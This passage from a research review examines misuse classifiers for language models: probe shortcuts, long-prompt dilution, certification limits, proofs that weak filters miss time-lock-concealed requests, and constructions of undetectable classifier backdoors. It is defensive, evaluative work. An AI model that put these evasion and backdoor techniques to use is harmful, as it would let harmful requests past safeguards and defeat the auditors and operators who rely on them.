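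The same probes correctly passed 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, an unfamiliar harmless set, but mostly because they labelled unfamiliar text as harmless whatever it contained. Four of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of either harmful set.

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained a classifier that only counts words and short runs of words. On familiar data it was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%, which was nearly as good as the probes. Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to separate the data sets, but the probes may not have relied on it, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

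The second experiment is better evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each harmful prompt with something innocent, keeping the length and grammatical structure. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then reworded some of the rewrites to remove the form of the originals, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the form must have caused most of the false positives.

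The third experiment used harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts.

Using the first or middle layer, or replacing the classifier with a small neural network, made little difference. However, when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could evidently identify these requests as harmful, but the probes had not learned to use that information.

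### How far the result applies to deployed probes

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't support their general conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They took at most 500 prompts from each data set, and the training data contained no harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. A probe could therefore rely entirely on form and still get nearly every training example right. Similarly, when Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, any style found under only one label could become a shortcut.

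In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 to detect harmful intent, and it worked well on unfamiliar data. They used HarmBench and Alpaca, two of the data sets in Wang's study, but first removed formatting differences between them. They also added harmful prompts disguised with jailbreaks, and harmless tasks that quoted harmful text. On data sets and jailbreaks not used in training, the probe had a better than 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

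The two studies used different measures, which may partly explain their disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted correct verdicts at a fixed threshold, while Smith and colleagues measured only how well the probe ranked prompts. A probe can rank prompts well and still miss most of the harmful ones, as Perspective did on ToxiGen. An operator could fix this by moving the threshold, but would first need labelled examples of the new data.

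The choice of data sets may explain more. Smith and colleagues noticed that in their early data, only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts from HarmBench were all instructions. Wang's training data probably had the opposite pattern, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to associate questions with harm would classify nearly all of HarmBench as harmless, as Wang's probes did. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

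*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) provides further evidence that the training data matters more than the choice of token. Its probe also reads only the last token, but at every layer. At each layer, it measures how far the activations point in the direction that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. A tiny neural network then classifies the prompt from seven statistics, such as how much this measurement rises through the layers and how steadily.

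They trained the probe on WildGuardMix alone and tested it on eight benchmarks. Its average F1 ranged from 84.7 to 89.3 out of 100, depending on the underlying model. It scored 90.8 to 95.8 on the benchmark from which Wang took the prompts with alarming words, but even a linear classifier that used only the models' first representation of the text scored at least 87.9 there. The new probe scored only 62.7 to 74.6 on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, so an operator can't assume that a probe that does well on some benchmarks will do well on others.

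The kind of training data matters as well as the amount. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes had 3,175 training examples, only a few times as many as Wang's. But cybersecurity experts had labelled the attack prompts and collected innocent security questions that resemble attacks, a kind of example that Wang's training sets lacked.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyberattack probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that included code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their simple linear probe missed nearly all the attacks in these long prompts because it used the mean, which diluted the signal from the attacks.

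An attention probe, the usual improvement on the mean, learns which tokens deserve more weight. A small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list, *y*. The probe then computes

score = Σ exp(*q* · *y*) (*v* · *y*) / Σ exp(*q* · *y*)

where both sums run over all tokens. The learned list *q* determines a token's weight, and *v* determines its contribution to the score. A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results.

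This design postpones dilution but doesn't prevent it. If the probe gives each token in a 20-token harmful passage 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the passage has 95% of the total weight in a document of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a document of a million. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues tried two new designs. MultiMax drops the weighting, takes each head's highest value of *v* · *y* in the text, and adds these values up. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. The table compares both with older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

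| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless conversations about security flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
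| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The moving average, which worked well in Anthropic's tests, caught nearly all the attacks here but also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for further work because it performed almost as well as an attention probe trained directly on long prompts, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

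They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs they examined both resembled MultiMax. AlphaEvolve's best design performed about as well as the rolling-window probe, and the differences between the leading designs were not statistically significant.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well linear probes can perform. When Kramár and colleagues tried their methods on public data sets, their linear probe did much worse than the plain linear classifier in an earlier study. They attribute this to training settings tuned for larger probes. Better settings might have reduced the linear probe's errors on short prompts, but could hardly have made averaging over 900,000 tokens effective.

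Kramár and colleagues' cascade consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on under 10% of cases, so it cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. It also made fewer weighted errors. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar improvement in some of their cascades. They think it happens because the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the first screens out many prompts that the second would have flagged wrongly. They warn that the improvement may not hold against attackers who learn to get past the first stage.

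Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the work. On attacks altered with publicly known jailbreaks, the mean probe missed 70% and the rolling-window probe missed 2.4%. On attacks disguised by another language model, the mean probe missed 48%, the rolling-window probe 42%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21%. The researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

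Detection was also weak for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, which an auditor could have learned from a table of sample sizes.

### A filter that compares activations with stored examples

A filter can also use activations without training a probe. kNNGuard, published in 2026, stores a model's activations for 50 allowed and 50 prohibited prompts. When a new prompt arrives, the filter takes the last token's activations at nine layers and finds the 13 most similar stored examples at each. It then classifies the prompt by a weighted vote of these examples, in which closer matches and more informative layers count for more. A second branch does the same with the output of a small separate text encoder. The filter uses the result from the more confident branch, or blends the two results if their confidence is similar.

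Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested the filter on two models with about 4 billion weights each. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the activation branch had a 74% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55%, where 50% is guessing. The combined filter's figure fell only from 78% to 72%, because the text encoder still worked. Someone who tested only the final scores would have missed that the activation branch was close to guessing on long prompts.

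Ronchetti gives three causes. The stored examples were all short, and activations change systematically as a text gets longer, so a long prompt has no good match among them. The text encoder processes only the first 256 tokens. The last token's activations have to summarise the whole text, which dilutes any short passage in it.

Adding a second set of stored examples, taken from long prompts, raised the activation branch from 55% to 72%. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 83%. The improvement from the longer examples is good evidence for the first cause, because nothing else about that branch changed.

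The evidence on dilution is weaker because the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts in this test set were about equally informative, so the harmful content was seldom confined to one short passage. This also explains why an encoder that read only the first 256 tokens could do well.

The second task was to detect answers that a source document didn't support, and the answer came at the end of the text. The encoder didn't reach the answer in any of the long examples. The activation branch did, but its ranking on long documents was only 61%, even with longer stored examples. Ronchetti's longest prompts had about 6,500 tokens, so none of these repairs has been tested at anything close to the lengths in the Gemini study.

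### Classifiers built from readable features

Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than raw activations, so researchers hoped that a classifier trained on these features would be one people could understand, and perhaps also more accurate on unfamiliar data.

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect prompts about biological weapons, some on features and some on raw activations (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). Performance was similar overall. Features did slightly better on most synthetic test prompts but slightly worse on prompts written by people when the model was Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a clearer advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated or re-encoded, with a ranking score of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and recommend raw activations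 where performance matters most.

They also built small decision trees, which classify a prompt by checking a few features in turn. A person can follow every step, but the trees performed worse than the other classifiers.

Smith and colleagues found that a classifier using about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. A classifier using only the single best feature could not even fit the training data. The researchers had expected features to help most on unfamiliar data, because a classifier with only a few inputs should have less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

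Part of the reason is that the autoencoder had lost useful information. A linear probe trained on activations rebuilt from the features did worse on unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations. The researchers also suspect that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it.

The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move from trying to understand models completely to using methods that researchers can test on practical tasks.

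ConceptGuard, originally named *LLMSymGuard*, goes furthest towards a filter with readable rules. Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an autoencoder on activations from the first layer of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Of 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to study. They used GPT-4.1 and measures such as word variety to sort these into 134 "rich" features, which responded to meaningful content, and 339 "junk" features, which responded to things like punctuation and stock phrases.

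Aswal and Hudelot's best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight rich features are strongly active on the same token. It caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 39.2% and wrongly blocked none. Aswal and Hudelot chose the rule and its settings by searching for the best result, which tends to overstate a method's performance, and they tested it on only 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

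The rule's false positive rate is too high for ordinary use. Among a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, it would correctly flag about 79 and wrongly flag about 216,000. The rule is also harder to interpret than it looks, because all the rich features responded to several categories of harm, and 131 of the 134 responded strongly to the broad category of illegal and dangerous activities. Anyone can check whether eight features were active, but that doesn't explain why the filter blocked a particular prompt.

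### Flaws in the training data

Readable features have been more useful for examining training data than for improving accuracy. In the Anthropic study, one feature that strongly predicted "harmless" responded to a formatting style unrelated to whether a request is harmful. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three of the synthetic data sets, and most of those examples were harmless. The classifier had learned to use the formatting as a shortcut, much as some guard models learned to treat refusal language as a sign of "harmless".

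Bricken and colleagues tested whether the shortcut could be exploited. They took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had scored as very likely harmful and made 900 altered versions based on what the feature responded to. Both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier scored almost all of the altered versions as harmless. For comparison, they also looked for shortcuts by examining the most heavily weighted raw activations. Alterations based on what they found there left most of the verdicts unchanged.

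This is the clearest case among the probe experiments of researchers finding an exploitable gap by reading internals and then confirming it with a test. Most of the guard-model studies started from successful attacks instead. The shortcut also affected the classifier that nobody could read, so an operator could use a readable classifier to find problems and deploy a different one. But these were experimental classifiers, and the altered prompts came from the classifiers' own training data.

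When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets, because these contained the same accidental pattern, but hardly changed on prompts written by people. A developer who tested accuracy only on the synthetic sets would have wrongly kept the shortcut.

Similarly, Smith and colleagues discovered that only their harmless prompts contained questions when one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. They corrected the data before training the probes that did so well on unfamiliar prompts. They acknowledge that the probes would presumably have learned the same shortcut from the uncorrected data, so the features contributed to the probes' success even though the probes outperformed them.

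ConceptGuard's features also exposed a flaw, though a less serious one. One junk feature responded to the first words of a fixed phrase that Aswal and Hudelot had put at the start of every prompt. The autoencoder was trained only on harmful prompts, so it had no harmless text from which to learn how the two differ.

Finding such flaws may not require an autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also thought at first that autoencoder features were good at revealing accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler methods. According to Smith and colleagues, one of these was to run an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and read the highest-scoring passages. Smith and colleagues think this would have worked on their data too, but they are not sure they would have noticed the question marks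 using only linear probes.

Features are also an incomplete record of what a model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations. Still, a developer who finds nothing suspicious in the features has little reason to conclude that the training data contains no shortcuts.

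## Mathematical proofs: certified regions and limits on filtering

Red teaming, the usual way to test a safeguard, covers only the attacks that somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many cases, including ones that nobody thought of. Researchers have begun to apply proofs to small misuse classifiers, but the results so far have been disappointing. Cryptographers have also proved that some filters must let harmful requests through, and that nobody can detect certain planted flaws even by reading the weights.

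### Checking a box at its worst point

Proving that a classifier catches all harmful text would require a mathematical definition of harmful text, which nobody has produced. Researchers who verify image classifiers prove something narrower, that no small change to the pixels of a given picture changes its classification. A small change is harder to define for text, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning. Verification tools also have to compute bounds on how much a change can grow from layer to layer, and in a deep transformer these bounds become too loose to be useful.

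Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoided both problems by analysing only a classifier's final scoring step rather than the text or the rest of the network. They ran known harmful texts through the classifier and recorded each text's last-layer activations, just before the final score, as a point *x*. The classifier scores each point as sigmoid(*w* · *x* + *b*), just as a linear probe does. The researchers drew a box around the harmful points and checked whether every point inside it scored above the threshold.

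A box contains infinitely many points, but only the lowest-scoring one needs checking. The sigmoid rises whenever the total inside it rises, so the lowest total gives the lowest score. Each activation also adds to the total separately. The auditor can therefore take each activation in turn and choose whichever end of its range adds less. If activation *i* ranges from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ in the box, the lowest total is

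*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If sigmoid(*z*_min) is above the threshold, so is the score of every other point in the box.

Suppose that the last layer has only two activations, with *w* = (2, −1), *b* = −1.5 and a threshold of 0.5. Two harmful texts produce the points (1, 0) and (2, 1). The smallest upright box around them has four corners:

| Corner | Total | Score | Does a known text produce it? |
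|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |
| (2, 0) | 2.5 | 0.92 | No |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |

The formula gives the score at the last corner, (1, 1). The smaller of 2 and 4 is 2, the smaller of 0 and −1 is −1, and 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Certification fails, although the classifier catches both harmful texts. There may be no text that produces the point (1, 1), so the failure could mean that the classifier misses some harmful texts or just that no text falls in that corner of the box. A pass would have been much more informative, because it would have ruled out a miss anywhere in the box.

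Kezins and colleagues reduced the empty space by rotating the box to line up with the directions in which the points vary most. In the example, a box rotated to follow the line from (1, 0) to (2, 1) shrinks to that line. The lowest score on the line is 0.62, so certification succeeds. They also tried several smaller boxes, each around a cluster of similar texts.

These measures help less when there are hundreds of activations. The standard version of BERT has 768 in its last layer. Suppose each of them adds an independent random amount between −1 and 1 to the total. The totals for actual texts would then have a standard deviation of 16. At the worst corner of the box, where every activation adds −1, the total would be −768, or 48 standard deviations below the average. Real activations aren't independent, but a box in so many dimensions still consists mostly of combinations that no text produces.

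### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes from 10,000 toxic texts in ToxiGen. All three classifiers failed certification at both thresholds tested, whether the researchers used one box or several.

The single boxes were certain to fail before anyone calculated *z*_min, because a box that contains a missed text has to fail and each classifier had badly missed at least one of the 10,000 texts. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against main thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Kezins and colleagues treat the missed texts as confirmation that the failed certificates reflect real gaps. The gaps are real, but running the classifiers on the texts was enough to find them. When several smaller boxes are used, clustering can leave unusual texts outside every box, so those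 failures could come from missed texts or from empty corners.

The boxes also fitted the harmful texts poorly. The researchers built them from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on 100 other toxic texts and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the toxic texts but also many of the harmless ones. A good classifier should give harmless texts low scores, so it would fail certification on this box too. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts, so even a successful certificate would have left out more than three-quarters of new toxic texts from the same source. Using several boxes raised the share of toxic texts contained to 28% at most.

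In ordinary testing, Llama caught all 100 toxic texts and wrongly flagged 3 of the 100 harmless ones. But catching 100 out of 100 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, and Llama did miss some texts in the larger collection. Some of these misses may be debatable. In one example from the paper, the prompt lists stereotypes about women but the reply is unrelated to them, so the correct label depends on whether the classifier should judge the prompt or the reply.

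### Certificates based on probability

The second method replaces the box with one or more bell-shaped clouds, known as a Gaussian mixture. A cloud is dense where harmful texts are common and thins out gradually, so unlikely corners count for very little. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so each cloud of activations produces a bell curve of totals. If that curve has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the share of the cloud that scores above a threshold τ is

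coverage = Φ((*m* − ln(τ / (1 − τ))) / *s*)

Here Φ(*k*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *k* standard deviations above its mean. With several clouds, the result is an average weighted by their sizes. Suppose a cloud has a mean total of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0, so coverage is Φ(1), or 84%. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a total of 1.39, so coverage falls to 35%.

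Kezins and colleagues calculated coverage at two thresholds. The main one gave the best balance of errors on the 200 test texts. The lower one was the lowest score of any of the 100 toxic test texts, so that the classifier would catch them all. For Llama, the two thresholds were the same. The table's figures for the share of harmless texts flagged follow from the precision figures in the paper.

| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic test texts caught | Harmless test texts flagged | Coverage |
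|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

BERT reached 100% coverage at the lower threshold, but at that setting it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The 100% is rounded, since at least one of the texts used to fit the cloud scored only 0.070.

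BERT's 55% is also puzzling, because the classifier caught 86 of the 100 test texts at the same threshold. Either those 100 texts were unusually easy or a bell-shaped cloud describes BERT's activations poorly. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts BERT caught would show which. For Llama, the researchers used clouds that leave out correlations between activations, because there are so many activations that estimating all the correlations would have taken far more data. So these percentages depend on how well the clouds fit. The calculation also treats harmful texts as arriving at random, although attackers choose which texts to send.

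Both methods have limits that a better fit wouldn't remove. They certify only regions built from known harmful texts, which in this study were all toxic language. A classifier that had never learned about weapons could still pass, so the methods can't find gaps in what a classifier covers. They also examine only the last layer, so they can't guarantee that a newly worded harmful text will land inside the certified region.

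An auditor also can't turn a low-scoring point back into text. This makes a failed certificate hard for attackers to exploit, but it also prevents the auditor from confirming the gap by testing the running system. Kezins and colleagues still advise operators to treat the results as sensitive. They didn't test any deployed guard, but training and verifying all three classifiers took about four GPU-hours, so trying the method on published guards would be feasible.

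### Filters weaker than the models they guard

Better verification could not certify every filter, because some filters are bound to fail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a filter screens prompts without access to the protected model's weights and has far less computing power than the model, there are possible models it cannot protect.

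The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. The squarings have to happen one after another, so more processors don't help. But whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

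For example, take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. They can therefore get the answer, 2⁴ = 16, without doing the ten squarings. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for anyone to work out from *n*.

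The model in the proof is an invented one with a hidden mode. It responds normally to ordinary prompts, but it can recover and obey a harmful request concealed behind a time-lock puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. The prompts that carry these requests are also computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones, which means that no program as limited as the filter can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. If the filter flags a share *f* of the harmless prompts, it follows that

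miss rate on the concealed requests ≥ 1 − *f* − δ

where δ is a very small number. A filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would miss about 99.9% of these requests. If such a filter is the first stage of a cascade and escalates 8% of harmless prompts, it will escalate only about 8% of the concealed requests.

Ball and colleagues also proved a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. In their proof, the harm becomes apparent only after a computation too long for the filter to run. They compare this to a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. But they were free to choose what counts as harmful in the proof, so it does not imply that a filter would fail to recognise instructions for making a weapon. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

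### How far the filtering theorem reaches

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the theorem as applying to every filter-based system, including any built with future technology. In the article, Gluch says the result shows that outsiders cannot align a language model without understanding its internals.

Gluch's own lecture at MIT the following April supports a narrower reading. According to the published notes, *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the theorem shows that somebody could build a malicious replacement for an honest model, not that any particular deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. Any user could trigger the replacement's hidden mode, but only if somebody had first built a model with that mode.

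In a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the use of an invented model. They argue that an outside body may impose a filter without seeing the model's weights, so the filter has to work for every possible model, and one counterexample is enough to defeat it. This is a good argument against a regulator that plans to rely on one external filter for models it can't inspect, but a much weaker one against an operator that trained both the filter and the model.

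The theorem may also require a larger gap in computing power than real systems have. According to Marinov and Fitzgerald, if the model can run for *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that run for fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is some constant below 1. If ε were 0.5, a model that ran for a million steps would defeat filters limited to about a thousand. A guard model a tenth the size of the chatbot it protects is weaker, but not necessarily by that much.

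The 2026 paper concludes that developers must devote at least as much to safety as to capability. That goes beyond the theorem, which concerns the worst case and sets no minimum error rate for a typical filter on typical requests. Ball and colleagues also report experiments in which widely used filters often failed, but those results are evidence about the filters tested and don't follow from the proof.

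The theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but it doesn't show that one would work. It also doesn't cover activation probes, which use the protected model's own computation instead of screening from outside. A probe could still miss the concealed requests if it wasn't trained to recognise them.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot see

A backdoor is a flaw that somebody plants in a model to control its output later. An outside company paid to train a misuse classifier could deliver one that does well in every test but contains a backdoor. Anyone who bought the secret key could then get a harmful input past the classifier by changing it slightly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable and gave constructions for two levels of access.

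The first construction works for any classifier and defeats auditors who have only black-box access. It adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input has no valid signature, the classifier gives the same verdict as before. To notice any difference, an auditor would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

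*Lecture 16* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes from the same MIT course, points out that an auditor with the weights could see the component that checks signatures. Here, reading the internals could reveal a flaw that queries would practically never find. But the auditor couldn't demonstrate the flaw on the running system, because producing an input that triggers it requires the key.

The second construction also defeats white-box auditors, but it applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The classifier computes a set of features cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *c*)), where *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random weights and *c* is a random number. It then classifies the input using a weighted sum of these features. A dishonest trainer chooses the lists so that they look random but share a hidden pattern. For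 a secret key *k*, every *g* · *k* is close to a whole number plus a half.

Adding *k* to the input therefore moves every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. When all the features change sign, so does their weighted sum, and the verdict flips.

To detect this backdoor, an auditor would have to tell the patterned weights from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way of doing so would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers. Access to the complete weights and training data does not help the auditor.

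This proof and the one about filters both assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. FAI's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, an article from an American policy institute, notes that mathematicians still don't know whether public-key encryption is fundamentally secure. A fast method for solving lattice problems would remove the guarantee that the second kind of backdoor stays hidden. A fast way to factor large numbers would defeat the 1996 time-lock puzzle, although cryptographers have proposed replacements based on lattices.

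### From simple networks to real classifiers

Guard models are far more complicated than the networks in the white-box proof. They have many layers, and training changes most of their weights. They also process words, which can't be changed by a small numerical amount the way an image can. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies another limit of the proof, which needs weights drawn from a known random distribution so that clean weights are well defined.

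The construction may also give its owner little advantage, though the backdoor would still be undetectable. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the 2022 random-feature classifier at least as well as the owner's inputs do.

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor with a stronger guarantee for deeper networks. It lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, which could cause false negatives. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one else can find such pairs efficiently. The backdoored weights also follow almost the same distribution as honest ones, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess. The auditor's advantage over guessing depends on how much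 the first layer compresses its input. For 100-fold compression, ignoring constants and some smaller factors, the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

This result requires the first layer to be random and fixed, the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary guard models aren't built this way.

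*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) uses a different method to cover language models. It assumes that the developer obfuscates the model before release, rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can understand its code. The form of obfuscation required is still impractical, and an operator could refuse to accept an obfuscated classifier.

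The simple construction, at least, isn't hard to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests detected no difference between backdoored and clean models.

These backdoors mainly benefit whoever planted them, since an outside attacker who lacks the key is in much the same position as the auditor. The random-feature backdoor is an exception once someone has used it, because the same key works on every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to get the key.

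### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The paper illustrates the idea with an unreliable calculator. Suppose it adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15% of inputs, and a user wants to know 17 + 25. Instead of entering that sum, the user picks a random number, say 6, and calculates 17 + 6 = 23, then 25 − 6 = 19, then 23 + 19 = 42. Each step has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the whole attempt is wrong at most 45% of the time. After many attempts with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't need to find out which sums the calculator gets wrong. (The exact argument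 uses arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.)

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work on models if the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a linear formula or a polynomial. These methods need only black-box access. In a paper from around the same time, Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the defender white-box access and likewise found that defence is possible in some cases and not in others.

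Nobody knows a simple formula for deciding whether a text is harmful, or a way to work out the verdict on one text from the verdicts on several random ones. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), also from the MIT course, lists as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would make this possible.

Another defence, randomised smoothing, runs the classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes the majority verdict. It works if the backdoor relies on changes much smaller than the noise. A trainer who knows how much noise the operator will add can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

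Operators can also try to prevent backdoors by requiring cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the classifier as agreed. The proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the code and data, because the white-box backdoor changes only the random numbers. The operator could supply those numbers. Alam and Saalmann caution that these techniques need more practical work to be efficient enough for large models, and that they can't stop a supplier from using malicious training data.

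### Accidental flaws

The backdoor proofs concern a trainer who deliberately chooses weights to hide a backdoor. Researchers found WildGuard's refusal shortcut and the formatting shortcut in Anthropic's experimental classifiers, neither of which anyone was hiding. Auditors have also found some deliberately planted flaws in controlled tests.

A different mathematical argument does apply to accidental errors. Choi and Wu explain that when inputs have many dimensions, almost every input can be close to an error even if errors are rare. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 random, independent bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of all possible inputs. Then about 99% of inputs are within 300 flipped bits of one it gets wrong. The words of a text are not independent, and changing 3% of them may change its meaning, so this figure can't be applied to guard models. The argument also shows only that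 nearby errors exist, and finding one may be hard for both auditors and attackers.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that all trained networks contain internal directions that could be exploited as backdoors. If so, an attacker could use a direction that training had already created instead of planting a backdoor. The paper builds backdoors in modern networks by amplifying such directions, and it conjectures, but does not prove, that these backdoors are undetectable. If the directions arise naturally, an auditor with the weights can also search for them, starting before the classifier is released.

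## Red-team trials of deployed classifiers

The proofs and component experiments concern classifiers that researchers built or downloaded. Public evidence about the classifiers AI companies run in their products comes mainly from red teaming. Anthropic has published the longest record of red-team tests, covering several versions of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers.

### Training from written rules

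Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the first version. The name comes from the "constitution", a set of written rules from which the company generates training data:

1. Staff write rules that list prohibited and permitted kinds of content. In the rules about chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is prohibited, and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted.
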